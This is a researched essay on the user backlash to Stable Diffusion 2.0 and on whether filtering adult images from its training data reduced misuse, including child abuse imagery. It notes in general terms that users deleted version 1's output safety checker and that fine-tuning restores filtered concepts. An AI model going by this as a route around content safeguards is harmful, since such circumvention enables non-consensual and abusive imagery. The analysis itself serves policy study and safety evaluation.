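# The User Backlash Against Stable Diffusion 2.0, November 2022

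## The November 2022 release and the complaints

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions called prompts. The company Stability AI released the first version to the public on 22 August 2022 and version 2.0 on 24 November. The new version made larger pictures and added several new tools, but it was much worse at producing nudity and recognisable celebrities and at imitating named artists. Many users were furious. Two separate technical changes caused these weaknesses. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it had replaced the component that reads the prompt. Many of the first complaints treated the two changes as one.

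### How Stable Diffusion works

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise. The developers add random noise to a picture and train a neural network to predict that noise. Once the network can do this at every level of noise, it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture is left. This takes a lot of computation because each step has to process every pixel. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training of the strongest models of this kind at 150 to 1,000 days of work for a single high-end graphics card. They reduced the computation by running the process on a compressed version of the picture.

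An autoencoder does the compressing. One half shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and the other half turns such a grid back into a picture. According to the copy of the version 2 model card hosted by Microsoft, each side shrinks by a factor of eight. A colour picture 512 pixels square, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four values at each point, or 16,384 numbers. The denoising network, a U-Net, works only on the small grid.

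The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers too. These enter the U-Net at several of its layers through a mechanism called cross-attention, which computes, for each region of the grid, how much weight each part of the prompt should have there. Training then minimises one quantity:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the developers added, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $y$ is the caption, $\tau$ is the text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's estimate of the noise. The caption appears only as $\tau(y)$. Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder and the U-Net together, but the developers of Stable Diffusion 1 used OpenAI's pretrained CLIP encoder and kept it fixed. If that encoder turned two names into nearly the same numbers, the U-Net could not draw them differently.

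The training images and captions came from LAION-5B, a public list of web images compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), it holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. LAION also published automatic scores for watermarks, toxic content and "NSFW" material ("not safe for work", meaning nude, sexual or pornographic), so that anyone using the list could drop images above a chosen score. Version 1 was trained on this material with most of the sexual content left in.

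### Open weights and the trouble with version 1

Unlike OpenAI with its rival generator DALL-E, Stability AI "released the whole thing," as the programmer Simon Willison put it in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). It published the weights of Stable Diffusion, the learned numbers that make the model work, so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home. DALL-E runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can refuse a prompt or withhold the result, while Stable Diffusion can run entirely on the user's own machine without any company supervising it.

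Version 1 shipped with a filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a "Safety Classifier", on by default, that removed unwanted outputs, and said users could readily adjust its parameters. Users could also delete the classifier, because it was a separate program that checked each picture after the model had drawn it. Without it, the model could still draw everything it had learned. The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally.

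Abuse started before the official release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* reports that the model leaked on 17 August on the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. A week later, the OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) listed fake celebrity nudes among the harms and noted that Reddit had banned several forums that shared such pictures. Both entries briefly summarize press reports, and they show that people were doing this within days but not how many. A worse possibility was child sexual abuse material (CSAM), since a model that has learned to draw both children and sex can combine them. The technology site Mezha.Media wrote in November that such models could do this, but it cited no case.

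Artists had a different complaint. Grzegorz (Greg) Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator of fantasy games, found that adding his name to a prompt had become a standard way to get an attractive picture. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reports that Lexica, a website that tracks prompts, counted 93,000 uses of his name with Stable Diffusion, about ten times as many as for Picasso or Leonardo. Rutkowski objected that the developers had used artists' names and works "without asking anyone for permission", and that the imitations were crowding his own paintings out of search results. He also pointed to a problem of consent beyond art, citing Lapine, a Californian artist who had found photographs from her private medical record in LAION-5B.

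The dispute continued to intensify in November. The art site DeviantArt launched its own generator based on Stable Diffusion and at first set members' work to be included in outside image datasets by default. This caused outrage, and the site reversed the decision the same day (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*).

### What Stability AI announced

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* lists the new model's improvements. OpenCLIP, a text encoder that LAION had trained with the company's support, replaced OpenAI's CLIP, a change that Stability AI said "greatly improves the quality of the generated images". The model could now generate images at 768 by 768 pixels as well as 512 by 512, and a separate upscaler multiplied an image's width and height by four, making 2048 by 2048 possible. The release also included a new version of inpainting, which replaces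 a chosen part of an image. The most novel tool was depth2img, which estimates how near or far each part of an existing image is and then generates new images with the same spatial layout. Everything still ran on a single graphics card.

Stability AI gave the adult-content filter half a sentence, saying that the model's training data, an aesthetic subset of LAION-5B, was "further filtered to remove adult content using LAION's NSFW filter". The model card gives the threshold as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and describes it as conservative. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* described the filter as "placed on the software", an understandable but important mistake. Version 1 had a filter on its output, but version 2.0's filtering happened before training, so the model was trained on few sexual images and had no output check for users to delete.

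Stability AI announced nothing about artists or celebrities and did not warn users that familiar prompts would stop working, so users found out by trying them. The most common guess was that the company had blocked artists' names or deleted their pictures. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* said that the company had removed most celebrity images and stripped modern artists' names from the captions. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, denied having singled artists out. "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," PetaPixel quotes him as saying. He attributed the change to the new encoder. He was less forthcoming about whether the company had wanted to avoid lawsuits, which Meyer thought was "a reasonable assumption." A paragraph on the subject in the announcement would probably have spared Stability AI some of the complaints that followed.

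### What users objected to

The most widely quoted remark, "They have nerfed the model," came from Reddit. To "nerf" something is gaming slang for weakening it in an update. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* quoted the remark on 24 November, the day of the release, and PetaPixel and Creative Bloq did so later. Nobody seems to have polled users, and much of the coverage draws on the same handful of posts, so it is a poor guide to how many were angry. The Algorithmic Bridge offers slightly better evidence, since its writer went through the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit and found "a step back" and "a regression" among the mildest verdicts there.

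The same day, The Verge quoted a Reddit user who called the change on nudity "censorship" and said that it went against the spirit of open source. Another user, replying to Stability AI on Twitter, accused the company of "forcing puritan values onto everyone" and added that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". The claim about paintings deserves more attention than the accusation of puritanism because someone could check how many harmless pictures the classifier removes along with the pornography.

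Few of the users whom reporters quoted complained explicitly about celebrities, perhaps because the best-known use of celebrity likenesses had got forums banned. Users did complain about the loss of artists' names. "What did you do to greg," one asked on 24 November on Discord, the chat service where Stability AI ran its official community. "It’s kinda an unpleasant surprise," wrote another. Many people had used Rutkowski's name to improve their images in general, whether or not they cared about his paintings, and they now had to find other ways to make a good fantasy landscape. On 29 November, Willison (2022) counted using his name among the "old tricks" that no longer worked.

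This helps to explain why complaints about names merged with complaints that the pictures were worse overall. One user quoted by Creative Bloq reasoned that most of the high-quality images had gone from the dataset and that a model "can’t create something it has never seen before". The principle is roughly right, but if Mostaque was telling the truth, the artists' pictures were still in the data, so half of the premise was wrong. The argument is stronger for pictures of people, because a filter that removes nudes also removes many clear views of the human body. That December, the organisers of a crowdfunding campaign promised a model that could "better handle human anatomy".

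The particular grievances rested on a principle that the person using the tool should decide what to make with it. One Reddit user wrote that the decision whether to make sexual pictures "should be in the hands of the end user". The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community for making pornographic images with the model: "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". Stability AI had encouraged this view in August, when its licence left ethics to the user and Mostaque called OpenAI's restrictions "paternalistic". Users who had taken him at his word had some reason to feel let down.

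The comparison is limited, though, because a brush holds no pictures and any skill in the painting comes from the painter, whereas much of what a Stable Diffusion user gets comes from other people's work. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that if the model is worthless without "in the style of", then perhaps the artists were right that its results had depended on their work. Stability AI had also chosen not to teach the model certain things, but users could still teach it themselves by fine-tuning, that is, by training it further on pictures they chose, so the company had not blocked anyone in the way that OpenAI did.

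### Users who disagreed

Some users made this argument. One wrote, "Do not freak out about V2.0 lack of artists/NSFW," and promised that naked celebrities would be back soon. The Verge printed a fuller version of the comment, which added, "anyway you already can." Version 1 was on thousands of hard drives, and the November release didn't affect it, so anyone who preferred the old model could keep using it.

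It was less clear how easily the missing material could be restored. The Algorithmic Bridge doubted that ordinary users could afford to retrain the encoder, since the work needs expensive processors, of which Stability AI had 5,408. A reader of the newsletter agreed that adding art and nudity back was a job for companies, and saw a structural handicap for open models. Midjourney, a closed commercial service, can train on sexual images because it can screen its customers' prompts. A developer that gives its model away cannot screen anything after release, so it has to filter the training data, which reduces quality more.

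Others liked the new model. PetaPixel quotes a user who found it "better at interpreting prompts and making coherent photographic images", and a tester of the depth tool posted on 24 November, "This has potential". Willison reported that negative prompts, in which the user lists what to leave out of the picture, worked "incredibly well". A few users sided with the artists. One asked members of the Reddit forum to imagine someone copying their work with a tool like this and leaving them unemployed. Another reader of The Algorithmic Bridge disliked the removal of nudity but welcomed the loss of names, reasoning that a model that imitated nobody in particular would attract less criticism and fewer laws.

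### Unstable Diffusion

The most organised response came from Unstable Diffusion, which set out to build the model its members had wanted. In December it opened a Kickstarter campaign. In its pitch, quoted in Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]*, the group complained that the last company to release open image models had given in to investors and put out a "heavily neutered version" of its earlier work. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* reports that for $25,000 the group would train on 75 million images, a third of them anime and cosplay, a third photographs, and a third art from ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, sites where working artists show their portfolios.

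The group also said that it would "exclude all children from our datasets". Mostaque had defended his filter by arguing that an open model could safely contain images of children or sexual images, but not both. Stability AI had kept the images of children, while Unstable Diffusion proposed to keep the sexual images. Since both would exclude one of the two, they were closer on this point than the talk of censorship suggests.

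The campaign easily passed its goal, raising $56,177 from 867 backers according to the entertainment site CBR. It also drew in artists, whom the quarrel among users had mostly left out. In a 10 December post reproduced by Game World Observer, the artist Karla Ortiz asked Kickstarter whether it would really host a project for "potentially non consensual" pornography whose selling point was stealing from Greg Rutkowski.

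Kickstarter suspended the campaign and published a statement on AI art at the same time. Carter (2022) reported the statement on 21 December in *Kickstarter shares policy for campaigns featuring "tricky" AI artwork*. The company had no firm rules yet, but it would consider whether a project copied artists' work, including through training data they had not agreed to supply, and whether it put anyone at risk of harm. Kickstarter had not yet taken backers' money, although Kotaku reported that they all got refunds. In *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, a backer who goes by darjr posted the company's message, which cancelled a $30 pledge before any charge.

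By then Stability AI had released version 2.1, on 7 December. Unstable Diffusion blamed Kickstarter's "capitulation to a loud subset of artists" and began collecting donations through its own website.

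## How the adult-content filter worked and what it cost

LAION had tried to remove illegal images from its list but left pornography in. Stability AI filtered its training data with LAION's punsafe scores, which run from 0 to 1 and estimate the probability that an image is NSFW. It dropped every image that scored above its threshold and trained version 2.0 from scratch on the rest. The threshold was very strict, and two weeks after the release the company admitted that the filter had removed a great many pictures of people.

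### How LAION's classifier scores an image

The classifier first uses the image half of OpenAI's CLIP to convert a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. A small neural network then turns the embedding into a score. Stability AI stopped using OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts in version 2.0, but its filter still used CLIP to process images.

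What the filter counted as NSFW depended on the examples its developers chose. For an earlier version of the classifier, which *LAION-5B* describes in more detail than the final one, LAION gathered about 682,000 images in five categories: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (pornographic anime) and "sexy". It treated the last three as NSFW, and because "sexy" was one of them, a picture without any nudity could probably count as NSFW. LAION also added safe-for-work pictures from WikiArt, a collection of paintings, to the drawing category. This should have kept the classifier from flagging landscapes and portraits, but we can't infer much from it about classical nudes. Nobody seems to have checked the complaint that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting".

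LAION tested this earlier classifier on 1,000 hand-checked images from each category. It caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. When nearly all the images are safe, a filter with that error rate can remove more safe images than NSFW ones. If 30 images in every 1,000 were NSFW, for example, such a classifier would remove 29 of them and 77 safe ones.

The final, CLIP-based classifier must have made fewer mistakes of this kind at the threshold LAION used, because it flagged only 3% of the whole list. But LAION did not specify that threshold, so we can't work out from the 3% how many images Stability AI removed at its own threshold.

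### What a threshold of 0.1 means

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists a threshold of 0.1, which is strict. Suppose the classifier gives a mountain landscape 0.02, a woman in a summer dress 0.15, a swimmer on a beach 0.60 and a pornographic photograph 0.99. A threshold of 0.1 keeps only the landscape, while the 0.98 threshold that Stability AI adopted for version 2.1 removes only the pornographic photograph. A higher threshold makes the filter looser, but some descriptions of the two versions get this backwards, perhaps because a higher threshold sounds stricter.

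If the scores are accurate as probabilities, an image with a score of 0.15 is 85% likely to be harmless, but version 2.0's filter removed such images. Removing too much may be reasonable, and OpenAI also preferred to do so when it filtered the data for DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that a developer can teach a model new things later with more data, but that it is much harder to make a model forget something it has learned. The argument is even stronger for a company that publishes its weights, since it can't take them back.

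### Training on the remaining images

Stability AI trained the model from scratch. This mattered because a network carried over from version 1 would have kept much of what it had learned about nudity. The first 550,000 steps used images 256 pixels square that had passed the NSFW filter and had an aesthetic score of at least 4.5, a separate automatic estimate of how attractive people would find a picture. The next 850,000 steps were at 512 pixels and used only images at least that large. Each step used a batch of 2,048 images. Stability AI then trained the 768-pixel model from that version for another 290,000 steps.

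Version 1's checker examined pictures after they were generated. According to Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, it converted each picture into a CLIP embedding and compared it with 17 fixed embeddings that represented sensitive concepts. If the picture was too similar to any of them, the user got a black square instead.

The checker often mistook harmless images for adult content. It blocked a picture of dolphins that Boykis wanted for a blog post, and Schramowski (2023) avoided using it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* because of its high false-positive rate. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* that it flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

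Each of these mistakes lost the user one picture, and the user could try again or delete the checker. A mistake by version 2.0's filter removed an example from the model's training data. Losing one example among many millions makes no noticeable difference, but when the filter keeps making the same mistake, one kind of picture becomes scarce in the data and the model gets worse at drawing it.

### The missing people and version 2.1

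In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI acknowledged that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users "had to work harder" to get similar results when generating people. The company attributed at least part of the loss to false positives. It also said that the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, subjects that an NSFW filter has little reason to remove. The admission is credible because a company has no obvious motive to invent a fault in its own two-week-old product, but Stability AI gave no figures.

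Stability AI repaired the models by training them further with a looser filter. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the details for both sizes. Stability AI trained the 768-pixel model for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. It trained the 512-pixel model for 220,000 more steps, all at 0.98. Because Stability AI did not start from scratch, it used the more loosely filtered data for only about the last 8% of the larger model's roughly 1.9 million steps.

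According to Stability AI, this was enough to improve anatomy and hands, bring back "many of the old prompts", and make the model much better at a range of art styles. The company said the new model could produce "fantastic images of people and pop culture" and that the filter still removed adult content. At 0.98 the filter removed only images with scores very close to 1, so only tests of the model's output can show how much nudity it could still produce.

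The company listed three differences between versions 2.0 and 2.1: "more data, training, and less restrictive dataset filtering". Nobody separated their effects, so the improvement in 2.1 doesn't prove that the filter was at fault. Some of it may have come from the additional 210,000 training steps. Version 2.1 kept the same text encoder, so the encoder can't explain why pictures of people improved, although it may still have been partly responsible for the worse pictures in 2.0.

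### What nobody measured

Stability AI does not appear to have published how many images the 0.1 threshold removed, or how many of those showed people. Without these counts, "dramatically" could mean a fifth of the people or most of them. The user jrtayloriv asked for the full list in *Can you release a list of all images that were filtered out*, hoping to train custom models on the removed images.

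Stability AI did not report a comparison between version 2.0 and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The only evaluation on its model card compares the version 2 models with each other, using 10,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. It does not give separate results for pictures of people.

The best independent evidence is the audit by Leu and colleagues, who ran LAION's classifier on photographs that were all supposed to be safe. They counted an image as flagged if it scored above 0.7. Among 11,685 pictures without people, the classifier flagged one. It did far worse on people, especially women:

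| Photographs | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Google Conceptual Captions (images from the web) | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| COCO | 5.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. The researchers also covered random parts of each picture to see which parts changed the score most. These were usually faces, particularly women's faces. In one picture the score depended mainly on a woman's face, even though the man beside her showed much more skin.

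These percentages do not apply directly to Stable Diffusion, because the researchers used neither LAION's images nor Stability AI's thresholds. The web collection may also contain more suggestive pictures than COCO. But every image that scores above 0.7 also scores above 0.1, so version 2.0's threshold, applied to the same photographs, would have removed at least as many women, and probably more. This makes Stability AI's account of the false positives much more believable. It also suggests that the people removed were disproportionately women, which the company did not mention.

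The audit shows which pictures the filter removes, but it doesn't show how much worse a model draws people as a result. Measuring that would require training models that differ only in their data. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study unsafe output, training the same text-to-image model on datasets with 0% to 9.6% unsafe images. A similar comparison in which people judged the anatomy would answer the question that users of version 2.0 were arguing about.

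### DALL-E 2 and the share of women

OpenAI had run a comparison of this kind before Stable Diffusion was publicly released. In June 2022 it described how it had removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2. To check the filters, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. It also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy favoured men less strongly.

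OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The filters had removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

The company corrected the balance by making some of the surviving images count more during training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

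$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the filters had removed many pictures of a certain kind, the surviving ones looked more typical of the unfiltered data. An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data got a weight of 0.8/0.2, so it counted four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" returned to within about 1% of their original values. Stability AI reported no such correction for version 2.0. Reweighting can only give more weight to pictures that survive, so it cannot replace a pose that the filter has removed completely.

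OpenAI showed that its filters reduced the share of women in the training data and that a model trained on the filtered data drew fewer of them. It hypothesized that the original data may have shown women in more sexual contexts and that the classifiers may also have been biased. The caption counts also cover the violence filter, so the sexual-content filter is not responsible for the whole 14%. OpenAI measured how often women appeared, not whether their arms and legs were drawn correctly. Its report therefore supports the claim that an NSFW filter can remove people by mistake, but it is not evidence that filtering ruins anatomy.

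OpenAI also later relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, according to *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It did so partly to gain training data and partly to reduce the bias against generating images of women. (OpenAI calls this lowering the threshold, whereas a looser punsafe filter has a higher threshold.) This was easier for OpenAI than for Stability AI because OpenAI also screened prompts and finished images on its own servers.

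### Stable Diffusion 3 and the woman on the grass

The argument about anatomy returned on 12 June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That day, The Next Web's *Stability AI launches Stable Diffusion 3* (2024) reported the company's claim that the model overcame common faults in hands and faces. By the next day, PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) had described badly distorted bodies. A woman lying on grass became the best-known example.

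Users again blamed the filter. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* quotes Stability AI's research paper, which confirms that the company used NSFW detectors to remove explicit images before training. The reporter did not know whether this had caused the distortions, and Stability AI did not answer his questions.

Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, a site where users share customised models, was more certain and blamed "safety for Stability AI". He had already made a similar complaint about SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, arguing that leaving penises out of the training data made fingers look wrong. This is possible, since the same network draws both, but he offered no test. Some users found that they got better images of bodies by listing NSFW terms in the negative prompt, which could have several explanations.

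The new model had beaten SDXL in the company's internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*, but users soon found that it did poorly with certain poses and with words that rarely appeared in the training data. This fits their suspicion about the filter, since one that often mistakes people lying down for pornography would make such poses rare. The bad pictures and the filtering are well documented, but the link between them is still a guess, because the poses might have been rare to begin with and the model's new architecture could have caused problems of its own.

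In October 2024, Stability AI conceded in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the June release "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". It announced the replacement with a picture of a woman lying on grass, which PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) interpreted as the company joking about itself. Stability AI had developed the model further since June, so the better picture doesn't show whether the filter had caused the June model's problems.

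## Whether the filter prevented abusive images

Emad Mostaque defended the adult-content filter as a protection against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), not as a judgement on pornography. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, according to The Decoder, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". The filtered models produced less nudity than version 1, but still a lot. Few people used them as a base for sexual models. But version 1.5, which predated the filter, remained the most popular base model among people who made CSAM.

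### Mostaque's argument

A text-to-image model can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. It can draw a horse in a spacesuit without having been trained on a picture of one, and a model that has learned to draw children and to draw sex can likewise combine the two. Removing illegal pictures from the data doesn't prevent this, because the model can learn both concepts from legal ones.

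Child-safety specialists accept this reasoning. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a 2024 case study by Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, describes two ways a general-purpose model can become able to produce CSAM. Its training data may include enough abuse images for it to reproduce them, or it may combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Both were possible with version 1.5, because its training data contained pornography, ordinary pictures of children and, as Stanford researchers found in December 2023, CSAM.

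Fine-tuning can restore what the filter removed. According to The Decoder, Mostaque made this point himself to reassure users who wanted nudity back, comparing Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that the community could top as it liked. This reasonably answers the complaint about censorship, but it weakens the argument about children, since offenders can also fine-tune the model.

Mostaque also said that no critic had given an intelligible reason for publishing a model that contained both kinds of image. In other words, the filter was worth having even if it only made abuse harder. That is a better reply, but its strength depends on how much harder the filter made abuse.

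### How much nudity the filtered models drew

Researchers can't test a model by generating CSAM, so they have counted nudity instead. Most generated images from a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, although many of the prompts don't mention nudity. They then used a program called NudeNet to detect exposed body parts. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) reported 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

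Later comparisons mostly used version 2.1, which had the looser filter, and counted body parts instead of images, so one picture could count several times. The categories in *Selective Amnesia* (2023) add up to 809 for version 1.4 and 555 for 2.1. *Set You Straight* (2025) gives 743 and 586, but *RealEra* (2024) had already printed identical figures, so the later paper probably reused them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, used only the prompts with the highest nudity ratings and reported 376 and 197. (Their separate categories for version 1.4 actually add up to 385.)

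| Comparison | Prompts | Version 1.4 | Filtered version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | all 4,703 | 796 images | 417 images (2.0) | 48% |
| *Selective Amnesia* | all 4,703 | 809 body parts | 555 body parts (2.1) | 31% |
| *Set You Straight* | all 4,703 | 743 body parts | 586 body parts (2.1) | 21% |
| Chen and colleagues | highest nudity ratings only | 376 body parts | 197 body parts (2.1) | 48% |

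*MACE* (2024) calls the gain from version 1.4 to 2.1 "only a minor improvement". That is a little harsh, because the body-part totals include armpits, bellies and feet, which there is little reason for a pornography filter to remove. In *Set You Straight*, the count of bellies fell only from 170 to 159. The total for buttocks, genitals and female breasts alone fell from 320 to 205, or by 36%.

NudeNet also makes mistakes. In *VisualErase* (2026), it flagged 36 of 118 cases in which a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy. Armour, blurred patches and covered people could all trigger it. False alarms probably make the filter look less effective than it was. If 100 of the images in each of Gandikota and colleagues' counts were false alarms, the real fall would be from 696 to 317, or 54% instead of 48%.

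Even so, version 2.1 could generate nudity, and a user who didn't get it on the first attempt could try again. *Selective Amnesia* tested each version by directly requesting 1,000 images of nudity. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 1,389 in the earlier version to 685 in 2.1, and detections of female genitals fell from 453 to 201.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, used a different detector, the safety checker that Stability AI shipped with version 1. They generated 40,020 pictures from prompts likely to produce unsafe, mostly sexual images. On average, the checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL, the 2023 model. Version 2.1 responded less to openly sexual words but still produced pictures of nude women for some prompts about art. The checker often flags harmless pictures, so the order of the three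 models is more informative than the percentages.

The old output checker may have worked better than the new training data, as long as nobody deleted it. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports that version 2.1 reduced nudity by 47.5% to 66.4% compared with the original Stable Diffusion, depending on the set of prompts, while a filter on finished pictures reduced it by 71.2% to 74.7%.

### What people built on Civitai

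These tests measure what the models could draw as released. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, since revised) looked at what people did with the models, counting the fine-tuned models on Civitai tagged NSFW for each version of Stable Diffusion. It also gave the ratio of NSFW to SFW ("safe for work") models. The last column, added here, gives the approximate number of SFW models, calculated by dividing the NSFW count by this ratio.

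| Base model | NSFW-tagged models | NSFW-to-SFW ratio | Implied SFW models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The gap in pictures was even larger. Three searches for sexual content returned at least 179,345 results for 1.x and 128 for 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues call this a "notable empirical success story" for data filtering.

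I think the figures support a much weaker conclusion. The number of NSFW models fell 199-fold from 1.x to 2.x, but the number of ordinary models fell almost as dramatically:

$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx \underbrace{\frac{75{,}700}{930}}_{\approx\,81} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.49}{0.20}}_{\approx\,2.4}$$

Most of the fall therefore reflects how few people built anything on 2.x. If 2.x had attracted as many ordinary models as 1.x and kept its own ratio of 0.20, Civitai would have had about 15,000 NSFW models based on it. That would still be a reduction of more than half, but not a near-disappearance.

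The filter may also have caused some of the 81-fold fall. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, which gave users with no interest in pornography a reason to stay away. But Stability AI changed the text encoder at the same time, so familiar prompts stopped working, and version 1 already had a community and a growing collection of add-ons. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture or the community's preferences may have contributed. We can't tell from a handful of Reddit comments how much each of these factors mattered.

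Even if the filter was the only reason for the low 2.x count, people who wanted sexual models would have used 1.x instead, where the 37,075 models are. The 2.x count is evidence that the filtered model was unpopular for this purpose, but not that the filter reduced the total number of sexual models.

SDXL had the highest ratio of the three, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on NSFW images. But SDXL's technical report does not describe its filtering, and Wu and colleagues guessed the opposite, because SDXL produced the fewest unsafe pictures in their tests. The head of Civitai also complained that SDXL's training data lacked some explicit anatomy. If Stability AI did filter that data, then users built 19,015 NSFW models on a filtered base, and the supposed link between filtering and low sexual use is mostly unsupported. I don't know which guess is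 right.

A model that generates sexual images does not necessarily generate abusive ones. Kamachee and colleagues used NSFW content as a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery because searching for the imagery itself raises legal and ethical problems. They acknowledge that some of the models specialise in cartoon characters.

### Version 1.5 stayed available

Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022, about a month before Stability AI released 2.0. Two years later, Thorn reported that 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. They mostly used versions that other people had trained further on adult sexual material. Thorn did not discuss version 2.x, so it offers no direct comparison, but its finding points to a serious limit on the filter, which could only prevent misuse by people who would otherwise have switched to the new model.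 Stability AI could not recall the old model, and it had given users who wanted pictures of people little reason to move to the new one.

Thorn thought that even if the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had curated their data properly, the effect "would have been limited" unless the hobbyists who later fine-tuned the model had been equally careful. It still regarded such curation as crucial.

Kamachee and colleagues call this sort of pessimism the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that safeguards can reduce harm without being perfect, because many people give up when something takes effort. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, and point out that many people who make fake sexual images are minors with little technical skill. This seems to me a good reason to filter new models in general, but it's much less persuasive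 for version 2.0, because version 1.5 took no more effort to download.

The overall problem grew. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover more than generated pictures, and nobody knows how many there would have been if Stability AI had released version 2.0 without the filter. An unfiltered 2.0 might have given offenders a better tool sooner.

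Version 1.5 was eventually removed from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. David Evan Harris, who had been urging the organisations behind the model to act, announced the removal in September 2024. A Hugging Face representative indicated that the company had not removed it, and Thorn thought Runway probably had. Copies remained on GitHub and Civitai.

### Removing children instead

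Mostaque's other option was to keep the sexual images and remove the children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this approach by comparing more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children. The best one found 93.9% of them but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. If 7% of LAION-5B's 2.32 billion English-captioned images showed children, a 6.1% miss rate would leave about 10 million pictures of children in the dataset.

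The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in for CSAM, a child wearing glasses. It took only a few more attempts to produce such an image with the filtered models, although the children looked at least six years older. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection, and it could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering gives closed models only a little protection and open-weight models none.

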